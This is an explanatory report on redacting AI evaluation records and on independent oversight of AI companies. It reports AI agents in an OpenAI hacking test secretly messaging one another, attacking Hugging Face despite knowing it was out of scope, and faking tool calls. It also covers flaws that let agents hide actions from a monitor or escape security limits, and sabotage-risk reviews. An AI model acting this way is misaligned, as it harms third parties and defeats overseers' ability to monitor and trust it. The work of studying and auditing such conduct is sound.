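Inserting false details protected people best, but it would corrupt an evidence record, and some models treated the resulting contradictions as transcription errors. Targeted redaction protected them almost as well without inventing anything. To do this, Wen and Li trained a small model on records of earlier attacks to find the combinations of details that had revealed people's identities. They did not test how useful the redacted transcripts remained.

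Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) found in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* that agents sometimes linked records to individuals without being asked. An outside reviewer who uses an agent to analyse a log could therefore learn a name that Company A had removed, even without looking for it.

### Facts withheld from training data

A model can also piece together removed content during training. Developers sometimes remove documents on a dangerous subject from the training data, but hints may remain scattered through the rest. *Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein et al., 2024) tested whether a model can combine such hints. The researchers further trained GPT-3.5 on about 25,000 statements of the distance or direction between known cities and places with codes such as "City 50337". None of the statements identified the city behind a code, and the known cities were all at least 2,000 km from the hidden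 one. When asked for the hidden city's name, the models answered correctly 56 per cent of the time on average.

The model did much worse when it received up to 200 of the statements in its prompt and had to answer without writing out any reasoning. It therefore seems to have combined the clues during training, when nobody could read its reasoning. Treutlein and colleagues doubted that the models of the time could do this with dangerous knowledge, which would require much more complex inferences from messier data.

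*Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) later found similar behaviour in another setting, where some models trained to make risky choices could afterwards describe themselves as risky. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes a more thorough way to remove dangerous subjects, using a filter that searches documents for blocklisted terms and then sends suspicious ones to a trained classifier. Over 90 per cent of documents contain no more than two of these terms and skip the classifier, so scattered hints could survive in them.

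Some evidence suggests that larger models don't simply reconstruct what a filter removes. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites experiments by Rathi and Radford in which filtering reduced performance on the removed subject more in larger models. But the largest had only 1.8 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, made a removed subject harder to relearn by suppressing it during training. To catch up with an unfiltered model, a small model trained this way needed over 20 times as much medical text as one that had only been filtered. This measures how hard it is to reteach the model the subject, not how well the model can infer the subject from hints.

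Published redacted records from many companies may enter the training data of later models. A model could then work out removed content by combining clues that no single reader would have seen together.

### Safe releases that combine

US classification rules account for this kind of combination through *classification by compilation*. Under President Obama's 2009 Executive Order 13526, officials may classify a collection of unclassified items if together they reveal an additional association or relationship. That association or relationship must itself qualify for classification, and the individual items must not already reveal it.

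US agencies use a related argument, the *mosaic theory*, to refuse requests under the Freedom of Information Act. They argue that a harmless-looking document may reveal something sensitive to an adversary who holds related information. Pozen (2005), in *The Mosaic Theory, National Security, and the Freedom of Information Act*, accepts the theory as essentially valid, but objects that agencies have applied it too broadly and in ways that requesters cannot disprove, since an agency can say of almost any document that some unknown adversary may hold the related information. Pozen therefore wants judges to examine such claims more closely. An AI company could use the same argument to withhold a whole log in which no single line is dangerous. The executive order implies a better standard, under which the holder has to identify the additional fact that the combined information reveals.

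Computer scientists call this the *inference problem* in multilevel databases, which store records with different labels together and show each user only what the user's clearance permits. Suppose a database shows everyone each employee's rank and the salary for each rank, but keeps individual salaries secret. Anyone can look up a colleague's rank and then the salary for that rank. Neither query breaks the rule against reading data above one's clearance, but together they reveal the colleague's salary.

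Company A could make the same mistake with two summaries:

- Summary 1, for a university: "M was most accurate on the questions from Laboratory 2."
- Summary 2, for a testing institute: "Laboratory 2 wrote the questions on Organism K."

Company A wants to hide which organism M is most accurate on, because an attacker could use this to decide where to seek M's help. The first summary doesn't name an organism and the second doesn't mention M's performance, but anyone who has both learns that M is most accurate on Organism K.

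Replacing "Laboratory 2" with "one laboratory" in either summary would break the link. The shared register of removed items described earlier would not reveal the problem unless it also listed forbidden combinations. Even forty transcripts make 780 pairs and 9,880 groups of three to check.

A database can keep a history of each user's queries and refuse any query whose answer would let the user infer withheld information. But the refusal may itself be a clue, two users can pool their answers, and the database has no record of what users have learned elsewhere.

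### From names to hazardous methods

Most of the experiments above involve recovering identities, and their success rates may not carry over to dangerous technical content. A name comes from a finite list, and an attacker can often confirm it on the web. A missing procedure has many possible versions, may appear in no public source, and may take a laboratory to check. But chemistry and biology limit what a missing step can be, so someone who understands the subject may be able to derive it, which nobody can do with a person's name.

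A guess at removed text can be convincing but wrong. Hossain, Salvador and Karmaker (2026), in *Evaluating Whether LLMs Can Reliably Connect the DOTs?*, had 20 language models fill gaps of one to three sentences in stories, news articles and encyclopedia entries. A small model, Gemma 2 2B, received the highest quality rating, 4.02 out of 5, but several larger models wrote sentences closer to the originals. If the removed text were a step in a dangerous procedure, a fluent but incorrect guess might mislead a novice, while an expert would spot the error.

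Experts, however, have less to gain from filling the gap. An expert who can supply the missing step from memory could probably have worked out the procedure without the record. A novice who can't fill the gap alone might do so with a strong model, and would then have learned something new. So Company A can't conclude that the redaction failed just because an expert recovers the removed text. It also needs to know how much the record helped.

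### A test before release

Company A can measure this because it knows what it removed. Unlike RedacBench, a release test also has to establish whether the reader could have guessed a removed fact without the record. The test has four steps:

1. List the removed items and decide in advance what counts as recovering each one.
2. Give a capable model and a domain expert only what outsiders already know, such as the test's topic and earlier publications. Ask for their best guesses and how confident they are.
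3. Give them the redacted record and ask again.
4. Subtract the first result from the second.

Suppose Company A removed 20 items.

| Reader | Recovered with the record | Recovered without it | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model with web search | 9 | 3 | 6 |
| Domain expert | 14 | 13 | 1 |

The expert recovered more items than the model, but the record helped her with only one, compared with six for the model. Anyone with access to a similar model could get the same help. Company A should review those six items individually, since one critical step may matter more than five harmless names. It could also test a novice working with the model.

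Treutlein and colleagues made a similar correction for lucky guesses by measuring how often a model gave the right answer for one code when asked about another. Wen and Li ran models with and without web search but always supplied the transcript, so their results show how much searching added but can't show the transcript's contribution.

The expert has to guess without the record first, because she can't forget it afterwards. The model can start afresh each time, and Company A should run it several times, since agents often find different candidates on different runs. Confidence in each guess also matters, because the record may make the expert or model nearly certain of an answer they had only suspected. The expert needs clearance for the removed content in case she works it out. The model's web searches can also leak that content, for instance if it enters a partly recovered procedure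 into a public search engine, so Company A may have to give it an offline copy of public sources instead.

A model that refuses to answer can make a bad redaction look safe. When Wen and Li told models not to identify anyone, Gemini 3.1 Pro named none of the 143 people correctly, but its searches still turned up the right name for 62 per cent of them. Testers should therefore examine what the model found as well as its final answer, and use a version that won't refuse the task.

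A pass applies only to the models and sources available at the time. Li warns that more of Anthropic's interviewees may become identifiable as their papers appear, and the match that Li rejected could become certain once the project is published. Company A's later publications can also supply information that helps readers work out what was removed. Models also improve. On Wen and Li's 143 transcripts, GPT-4.1 Mini, from April 2025, used web search to identify 42.0 per cent of the people, while GPT-5.6 Terra, from July 2026, identified 95.1 per cent at its highest reasoning setting. Part of that gap exists because GPT-4.1 Mini was a small model even for its time.

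Each pass therefore needs a date and a list of the models, search tools and earlier releases that the testers used. Company A should repeat the test when any of these changes substantially. If the record then fails, Company A can only stop releasing related material, so the first test should leave a margin. For example, testers could give the model hints or private sources that attackers don't yet have.

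## Letting reviewers read the originals under supervision

A holder can let a reviewer read the full record on the holder's premises without taking a copy. This avoids releasing a redacted version whose gaps later models may fill. The holder then has to check only what the reviewer takes out, which may be 20 pages of notes instead of 10,000 pages of logs.

### From the reading room to the public report

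Suppose Company A opens all 40 transcripts to the reviewer of question 17. The two sides first agree in writing on the questions she will answer and the records she needs. She works in Company A's office with a staff member beside her, on a company laptop that never leaves the building and can't connect to the internet. The laptop logs every search she runs. Before she leaves, someone checks her notes for the names of the organism, the medium and the cause. She then writes a private report for Company A, in which she can quote anything, and the two sides prepare a public version.

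A reviewer reading the originals would soon see that M had opened a file named "Organism X, answers", and one search would show that it did so on 12 questions. No editor has to guess beforehand which lines she will need. Company A redacts the public version only after she has reached her conclusions, so she knows exactly what it leaves out.

Company A can use a search log to catch a reviewer who looks for training secrets, but it can also see what she suspects before she has finished. Employees may speak less frankly when a colleague is listening. Company A could ask someone outside the tested team to keep the log, and it could let the reviewer hold some interviews in private.

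A company can also limit how quickly data leaves its machines. Apollo Research, which tests whether models secretly work against their developers, wants outsiders to examine models partway through training, which would require reading raw chains of thought in bulk. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), Apollo would keep this material on developer-controlled machines and restrict the flow of data out of them. A dishonest reviewer might still get a page out, but not the whole archive.

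### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of AI agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face. Two METR employees and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety, then went to OpenAI's offices to examine the evidence. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what the three found and the terms they worked under.

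OpenAI set the period under investigation, June 26 to July 13. The two sides agreed on seven questions, including what the agents did, how they reasoned and whether they tried to hide their actions. OpenAI had asked for the question about whether the test itself contributed to the misbehaviour. The agreement excluded how the behaviour arose in training, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the breach extended, and whether the company's own investigation and planned fixes were adequate.

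OpenAI first planned a single two-day visit at the end of July. It supplied about 285 transcripts, picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. A set chosen that way can't show how many agents saw the message board but did not attack Hugging Face. The investigators pointed out gaps in the data, and OpenAI invited them back for two days in early August and two more in the middle of the month. On the last visit it supplied 1,196 transcripts, selected by a simpler search for any agent that had used the board. From these the investigators could estimate that over 90 per cent of the 533 agents active on the board as the attack took off had quickly joined the attack.

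The reviewers worked with about 1,300 transcripts, including raw chains of thought, and 1.2 million entries from the message board. To test how complete the transcripts were, they drew 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript each came from. They concluded that the agents in their set accounted for well over 95 per cent of the board's activity. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. But they couldn't run the main model behind the attack and had to ask OpenAI for data instead of retrieving it themselves.

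The extra days also let Wijk and colleagues correct a misreading. They explain in a footnote that until the third visit they thought "PHASEONE" in the messages meant a stage of the agents' project. It was an agent's name, and usually referred to the agent that had organised much of the work.

The investigators' private report to OpenAI quoted over 100 passages of raw reasoning. OpenAI, citing intellectual property, allowed only thirty in the public version, so the investigators paraphrased others. They put each paraphrase in curly braces and used angle brackets inside it wherever they weren't sure what the agent meant. One reads: {The fetched paths of other users are in the cache. This is important.} A reader can tell from this what the agent noticed, but not what words it used. Another has the label "[Excitement]" in place of what the agent wrote when its trick worked. The raw excerpts preserve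 the tone. In one, an agent writes "OH MY GOD!" when it discovers the board.

These signs partly solve the problem with paraphrase by showing readers which words are the model's and which are the investigators'. They don't help readers judge whether a paraphrase is fair, or whether the thirty raw passages are typical of the hundred. OpenAI also removed part of one agent's name, some figures, and some context on how the main model was trained and used. The next section examines the report's opening statement on whether the redactions mattered.

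The investigators had access to the originals but gave most of the reading to AI agents, because many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens. A person reading 250 words a minute would need about 50 hours to read one million tokens, or roughly 750,000 words. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, and the investigators then checked selected passages themselves. They estimate that this work used about $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI provided free.

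The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that about 5 per cent of the attackers also ran on. According to Wijk and colleagues, the model made errors that they did not notice for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. This may have made the attackers look better behaved, or better coordinated, than they were. The investigators saw no sign that the model had lied to them but couldn't rule this out. The original transcripts were not entirely reliable either. At least 96 contained faked tool calls, because the attackers had learned to display one command while running another. The fakes the investigators found were all small, obvious tests.

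### Whether the investigation was independent

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that the investigation should not be regarded as a complete study because the visits were short and it used AI agents heavily. Its larger complaint, about the programme that followed, is that no inquiry is truly independent if the company has the final say over much of what outsiders examine.

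The investigators supply some of the evidence for this complaint. OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the broad scope and terms of the investigators' work. The investigators also changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after hearing the company's comments. In a footnote, Wijk and colleagues say they knew their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents, and that this affected their judgement calls while drafting and redacting it. They stand by their conclusions. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation group Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know they give something up in return for privileged access.

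There is also evidence of the investigators' independence. They took no payment, and OpenAI gave them more data when they criticised what it had provided. They also published unflattering findings, including that agents had recognised the attack as out of scope and joined in anyway. The kind of pressure they describe is more likely to soften the wording than to reverse a conclusion, though readers who see only the final text can't tell how much it was softened.

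The limits on scope are more serious than the editing. OpenAI's report says that cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the model responsible, and that training then reinforced the behaviour. This may matter more for future models than the details of the attack, but the agreement kept the investigators from examining it, so the public still has only the company's account. According to MINT Research, Michael Chen, an AI adviser to California's Office of Emergency Services, called for a third party to investigate what happened during training.

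### Who controls the published findings

Shortly before the investigation, METR had evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under stricter terms. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's post, and the company had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. The two sides informally understood that the review would cover only confidentiality, and METR says it changed no conclusions because of the review. METR still warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

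During the Hugging Face investigation, METR and Redwood were also testing OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents. From July 21 to August 11, each sent one researcher, who could read internal code and documents and speak to some technical staff. OpenAI employees accompanied the researchers, who used company devices that stayed on the premises. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they found a way for agents to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitor, and a way that OpenAI's coding agents might escape security limits and act with their users' full permissions.

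OpenAI received a 61-page report on the pilot, while the public received a broad summary in October. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and METR and Redwood couldn't independently disclose what it had redacted. There is a security case for redaction, since a detailed account of how to evade a monitor would help an attacker. OpenAI says it has patched the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes. Readers of the summary therefore have to trust OpenAI about the fixes and have little information with which to judge the original flaws. According to UA.News' *Evaluators find vulnerabilities in OpenAI monitoring system*, the evaluators said the pilot was never meant to make the monitoring system fully transparent to the public.

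By then the two leading companies had made larger promises. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and days later OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence". But two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that, as late as October 5, both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators based in their offices could publish. One of them said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have progressed by October 8.

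Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, conclusions and publications, but it reserved the right to approve reports by new firms while it established a working relationship with them. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval over the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions.

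The two replies raise different problems. A right to approve reports by new firms gives Anthropic the most control over the evaluators with the least experience of its systems, who may also be the least able to resist pressure from the company. OpenAI's version depends on what counts as confidential, and another source told Reuters that the secrets companies most want to protect can overlap with the facts needed to judge a model's risk. For instance, the number of tokens in a transcript might reveal both something about a model's design and how long it can work unsupervised. Both companies also choose their own evaluators. Miles Brundage, who runs the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), has suggested a rule that companies may pay for audits but not choose the auditor.

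On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations that would work inside the company: Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo is sending six people for four months. Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, has six weeks to assess OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour. The table compares the terms Apollo and Transluce have published with those from the summer.

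| Work at OpenAI | What OpenAI can keep from the public | What the evaluators can say about it |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face investigation | Any non-public information except the broad scope and terms | Where OpenAI made redactions, in agreed wording, and whether others were important |
| Monitoring pilot | The full report, and sensitive information in the summary | Nothing about the redactions unless OpenAI agrees |
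| Apollo's assessment | Confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable | How the redactions affect its conclusions |
| Transluce's assessment | Non-public information, and all results on models used only inside OpenAI | Whether the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions, and which requests for access OpenAI refused |

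The November terms are clearly better on disclosure than the pilot's. Transluce will also give its complete findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and can take disputes to the committee. This means someone other than the managers under review will see the findings that are withheld from the public.

However, the ban on publishing results about internal models is a large exception. In the Hugging Face attack, about 95 per cent of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. If the investigators had worked under Transluce's terms, they could have published almost nothing about the agents' behaviour. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* discloses this restriction, and also that OpenAI decides on any request for further access.

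Apollo accepted an unusual condition on its interviews with OpenAI employees. According to the newsletter TheZvi, Apollo can publish what they say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. The rule protects the company from an employee's careless or mistaken remark, but it could also suppress a true one. Suppose an engineer tells the reviewer of question 17 that the whole team knew about the answers file. If no document proves it and Company A won't confirm it, she can report only that Company A declined to confirm something.

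The other two arrangements are harder to compare. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error. OpenAI concedes that this is narrower than the survey METR had proposed. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, is doing something closer to consultancy than to an audit, because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some of them.

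Critics mostly object to the limits on access. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised assessors "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce says the access it has is not comparable to that. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, points out in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor can read the company's internal chat and that only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

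This matters most for problems nobody has written down. TheZvi adds that OpenAI had recently dismissed three safety researchers closely involved with the Hugging Face report, ostensibly for improperly sharing information with outside collaborators, and that this might discourage others from speaking. OpenAI answers that no standards yet exist for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI also says assessors will receive some of the resources its own researchers use, including source code and training data.

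### Tests in which neither side sees the other's data

Supervised reading protects the developer's secrets, but evaluators also have secrets to protect, such as their test questions. An evaluator that tests a closed model in the usual way sends its questions to the developer's servers, where the developer could read them and train later models on them. The developer could instead send the evaluator the model's *weights*, the numbers a model learns in training, but it would then risk the theft of its most valuable asset.

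A *secure enclave* lets both sides keep their secrets. It is a sealed area of a computer whose memory stays encrypted while in use, so even the machine's owner can't read it. The hardware also produces an *attestation*, a signed statement of which program is running, so neither side can secretly swap in a different one.

In August 2026, Google and AVERI reported using an enclave to test the model Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. MINT Research describes the procedure. Both sides first approved the code. Google then sent in the encrypted weights, and AVERI sent in encrypted questions from an unused reserve of the AILuminate safety test. The enclave ran the model on the questions, and only AVERI could decrypt the answers. AVERI graded them and gave Google a confidential report.

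The difficult part was approving the code, because each side's programs contained trade secrets. The designers solved this with a form of redaction. A company may hide parts of its program, but the hidden parts can use only operations from an approved list, none of which can reach the network. The evaluator can then approve code it can't read, because that code can't send out the questions.

The trial fell short of this design. Some of Google's code was neither open to inspection nor limited to the approved list, and AVERI accepted this. Google also owned the cloud service that ran the enclave, and Google's services signed and verified the attestation, so AVERI still had to trust Google to some extent.

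Enclaves have had few other uses in AI testing. Singapore's AI Safety Institute tested Gemini with its own private questions. That trial fitted on a single processor, whereas the largest models need many, and its designers next aim to use larger clusters. In a 2024 demonstration with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute, the small, outdated GPT-2 stood in for a frontier model, and five rows of public data stood in for a secret biology test. Encryption slows the computation by less than 5 per cent, according to the chipmaker NVIDIA. Most of the cost came from legal agreements and code review.

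Other methods need no special hardware. They descend from the *millionaires' problem*, in which two people want to learn who is richer without revealing their wealth. Suppose three companies want to publish their total number of serious incidents while keeping their individual numbers secret. Company A adds its 7 incidents to a large random number, say 5,218, and passes the sum, 5,225, to Company B. B adds its 4 and passes 5,229 to Company C, which adds its 9 and returns 5,238 to A. B and C have each seen only a number that looks random. A then subtracts 5,218 and announces the total of 20.

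The total still reveals something. Company A can subtract its own 7 and learn that the other two had 13 incidents between them. If A and C share their numbers, they can work out B's exactly. With only two companies, each could subtract its own number from the total to get the other's, however good the method. These techniques protect the inputs during the calculation, but somebody still has to decide whether the answer is safe to release.

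An enclave's outputs can also reveal secret material. If a reviewer receives the total score for all 40 questions and then for 39 of them, subtraction reveals the result for the remaining question. A program that returns the model's full answers may reveal the secret questions themselves.

An output can also be safe to release but misleading. An enclave would have counted M's 32 correct answers accurately, but if the agreed program returned only the score, nobody outside would have learned about the answers file. Attestation shows only that the agreed program ran, so it would not reveal a flawed test. The evaluator therefore needs at least some transcripts, and the two sides must again decide who may read them.

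### Memory, rivals and attackers

Supervised reading protects long secrets much better than short ones, because a company can inspect a reviewer's notes but not her memory. She can't memorise a million-token transcript, but she can remember the name of Organism X or a one-sentence idea for training a better model. A reviewer of hazardous content therefore still needs a clearance, even if she leaves without notes or copies.

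Companies worry most about the training ideas, because a reviewer may later work for a rival. One of Reuters' sources said the measures under discussion included a ban on working inside two companies at once. OpenAI's November protocols provide for conflict-of-interest declarations and cool-off periods. Such rules are reasonable for individuals, but applying them to whole organisations would further limit the small supply of qualified evaluators. It would also make it harder for an outside team to pool what it learns across several developers, which Apollo argues is partly why such a team is valuable.

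Evaluators are also targets for theft. METR (2026) describes two incidents from that year that it regards as near misses. In March, one of its researchers was running AI agents on a personal server. A flaw in an app that AI had largely written switched off the login without warning, and an attacker got the key to METR's account with a model developer by asking an agent for it. Over three weeks, the attacker used about $600,000 worth of credits. METR was slow to notice because its own tests normally use a lot of computing and the credits were free. METR's separation of its staff limited the damage, since the key gave access only to public models and the researcher had no sensitive access.

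The second incident came closer to exposing confidential evidence. In May, attackers who may have been after unreleased models probed METR's public systems, tried stolen passwords and sent staff deceptive messages. During the same period, METR accidentally exposed a way to query the database behind its public transcript viewer, and a bug could have given outsiders access to unpublished results. Someone had also mistakenly put data from sensitive models in the database, which was supposed to contain nothing sensitive. An independent security researcher found and reported the bug. The attackers had tried the same entry point in passing, but METR found no sign that they had discovered the bug or read anything private.

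METR has since hired a head of security and moved its public services to an environment separate from its internal systems. The May incident also strengthens the case for reading on the holder's premises, because a transcript that never leaves OpenAI can't end up in the wrong database at METR. The incidents are less reassuring about evaluators' everyday security, since METR had certified controls that failed to prevent an ordinary mistake in both cases. METR published its account voluntarily, so other evaluators may have had similar undisclosed incidents.

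Keeping the originals on site doesn't protect the reviewers' own reports, which can be more dangerous to lose. An attacker who stole the monitoring system's logs would have to search them for weaknesses, but the 61-page report had already collected the weaknesses in one place. The report therefore needed at least as much protection as the logs until OpenAI had fixed them all.

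## Checking that redactions are justified and the record is intact

A reader who has only the redacted version of a record can't judge the cuts, because she doesn't know what they contained. Someone else has to read both versions and tell her whether the cuts were justified. But if the holder took some precautions when it made the record, she can check for herself that nobody has since altered the text that remains.

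### Four criteria for a cut

In 2025 Anthropic gave METR two versions of a report, one complete and one redacted, and asked it to comment publicly on the difference. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) applies four criteria:

- *Scope*: what kind of information the company removed, and how much.
- *Justification*: whether the reviewer agrees with the reasons the company gives in public.
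- *Balance*: whether the company's legitimate interests outweigh what the public would gain from the removed text.
- *Materiality*: whether the removed text bears on any point where the reviewer disagrees with the report.

Suppose a METR reviewer had compared the two versions of question 17. The cut was small in scope, since it removed only the line about the answers file from a long transcript. It was partly justified, because the file's name contained the organism's name. It fails on balance, because the editor could have redacted only the organism's name. It also fails on materiality, because anyone who read the line would have stopped trusting M's score.

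METR's wording of the last criterion is narrower than it needs to be. Removed text can also be the reason a reviewer *agrees* with a report, which leaves readers relying on evidence they can't see. In practice, METR checked for this too.

### Three reviews of Anthropic's reports

The 2025 report was about *sabotage risk*, the risk that a model acting on harmful aims of its own contributes to a later catastrophe. Anthropic argued that this risk was very low, but not negligible, for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and METR agreed. The redactions were fairly small and covered technical details of how Anthropic filters training data, trains its models and changes them between generations, as well as the status of some internal research. Anthropic marked each cut where it occurred, and METR confirmed this publicly, which gave readers some assurance that there were no hidden cuts.

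Anthropic said it made the cuts to prevent misuse and to protect commercially sensitive information. METR agreed that the removed text fit one of these reasons. It also found the balance reasonable, since publishing the details would plausibly have helped competitors and done little for safety or transparency.

But some of the removed evidence was material. Anthropic's argument depended partly on Opus 4 not being dramatically more capable than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7, and on Opus 4.1 being similar enough to Opus 4 for the same reasoning to cover both. The evidence included an estimate of the growth in *effective compute*, which is the computation needed to reach the same performance with a fixed set of algorithms. METR thought Anthropic was right to withhold the estimate but recommended that it summarise what it had removed. The final report therefore states that Anthropic gave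 METR the estimate and some details of how Opus 4.1 differs from Opus 4. METR named these as the only material redactions.

Readers learn from this summary that the evidence exists, who has read it and that it satisfied those reviewers, but not what it shows. METR couldn't directly verify the compute estimate, so on this point the public relies on METR, which relies on Anthropic.

METR's access also exposed a mistake unrelated to redaction. METR had asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, including several about whether training had put pressure on the model's chain of thought that could make it misleading. Anthropic first answered that any such pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found evidence that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. METR had also planned to test Anthropic's answers by interviewing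 employees who hadn't seen them, but had completed only one interview when it published.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) applies the same criteria to the report on Claude Opus 4.6. That report had five redactions, each explained in a footnote. Anthropic attributed four to "intellectual property protection". METR found that one of the four contained no intellectual property, although it was commercially sensitive. Anthropic attributed the fifth to "public safety reasons", but METR would have preferred "public safety and operational security reasons".

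These corrections matter because the public has little besides the labels to judge the redactions by. "Commercially sensitive" is a much looser label than "intellectual property", which suggests a technique that a rival could copy. A reader who sees "public safety" will assume the passage could help someone hurt people, and won't guess that Anthropic was also protecting its own operations.

METR concluded that publishing any of the five passages would have some downside for Anthropic and would not improve the public's understanding of the risk much. It added that Anthropic could publish some of the information in one passage with little downside. The redacted material did not greatly affect METR's conclusions.

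Information that Anthropic had left out of the report had more influence. METR asked more than two dozen questions, and the private answers led it to withdraw some objections and soften others. For example, the report gave results from SHADE-Arena, which tests whether a model can complete a suspicious side task without attracting attention. Anthropic told METR that these experiments had methodological problems and that Opus 4.6 probably performs worse than reported. METR became slightly less worried about the model's ability to hide side tasks, but slightly more worried that other experiments in the report had undetected faults.

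In another case, Anthropic had used an automated scan to look for training tasks that might reward power-seeking. It told METR privately that the scan had failed to run on 4 per cent of the tasks and that staff had done a basic check of those by hand. The text had never included these facts, so there were no redaction marks to show that they were missing. METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave such information out, and the public knows about these examples only because METR mentioned them.

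By May 2026 there were no marked redactions left to assess. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examines Anthropic's argument that Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. The argument relies on Anthropic's internal tests, its monitoring for signs that AI research is speeding up, and a survey of 16 employees. Anthropic's published report only summarises this evidence, and METR again did not assess whether it should have included more.

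The summary of the survey contained an error. Anthropic had asked whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools, and reported that no participant thought so. Five had first given a different answer, as Anthropic disclosed elsewhere, before the company followed up with them. METR learned that one of the five had never directly answered the question, so Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". The lowest estimate employees could choose was "<50% chance", so someone who thought the chance was 45 per cent would have given the same answer as someone who thought it was 1 per cent.

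METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but mainly because of other evidence, such as its own tests and the model's months of public use without incident. It called the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate. A document with no redactions can therefore be less informative than one with five. METR's criteria apply to text that a company writes and then removes, so a reviewer cannot use them when the company writes only a summary from the start.

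For both 2026 reports, METR published one review of the text it first received and another that took account of Anthropic's corrections. METR recommends the earlier review for the Opus 4.6 report (METR, 2026) and for the section on automated research (METR, 2026). The second review of the Opus 4.6 report dropped two significant objections and six minor ones. If METR had published only that version, readers would have thought Anthropic's original argument was stronger than it was.

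Anthropic could check all three reviews for confidential information before publication. In 2025 it made no changes. In 2026 it also had a general right to veto publication, which METR wants to remove from future agreements. METR reworded one minor objection to the Opus 4.6 report to reveal less about how the model's scale and training had changed. METR disclosed the change and said that none of its major conclusions depended on the missing detail. Anthropic also let METR say publicly that each review was under way, so people would have noticed if a veto had kept one from appearing.

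### The redaction summary statement

METR has since begun to sum up the effect of all redactions in one sentence at the top of a report. The sentence at the top of the Hugging Face investigation states that, except where the report notes otherwise, OpenAI redacted nothing else that was important to the conclusions. From the explanation that Wijk and colleagues give, the system works like this:

| What the company removes | What the reader sees |
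|---|---|
| Important information that both sides agree how to describe | A note where the information would have been |
| Important information that they can't agree how to describe | A qualified statement at the top |
| Information that the reviewers consider unimportant | Possibly nothing |

METR has not published a sample qualified statement. For question 17, it might read, "Company A removed information that was important to our conclusion about M's score, and we could not agree on how to describe it." Readers wouldn't learn about the answers file, but they would know not to rely on the score of 32 out of 40. Financial auditors issue a similar warning, called a qualified opinion, when they can't vouch for part of a company's accounts. The prospect of a qualified statement also gives the company a reason to compromise, because a vague warning on the first page could harm it more than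 a precise note on page 30.

An unqualified statement applies only to the reviewers' conclusions. In the Hugging Face investigation, the agreed questions did not cover training, so the context OpenAI removed about the main model's training could hardly have been decisive for the answers. A company can therefore redact more without affecting reviewers' conclusions if it lets them ask fewer questions.

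For the Frontier Risk Report, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR test their most capable internal models, read the raw chains of thought, and see confidential information about how the company used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided which confidential information METR could disclose. METR then wrote the public report. The companies saw a draft a week before publication but had no right to approve it, so METR had more independence than in its reviews for Anthropic.

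METR nevertheless warns that the exercise was not designed to provide robust accountability. One weakness is that a company could leave silently at any time before it approved the release of its information. If five companies had joined and the one with the worst results had left, the report would have described the other four, its statement about redactions would still have been true, and readers would not have known that a fifth had taken part. METR does not indicate that this happened, but the terms would have kept such an exit secret.

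Unlike Anthropic in 2025, METR also did not mark every cut. It mentioned a redaction only when it judged the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, a judgement it admits was subjective. The companies removed several interesting details that supported METR's main claims, and the report does not show where. Those claims may still be sound, but readers have fewer ways to check them.

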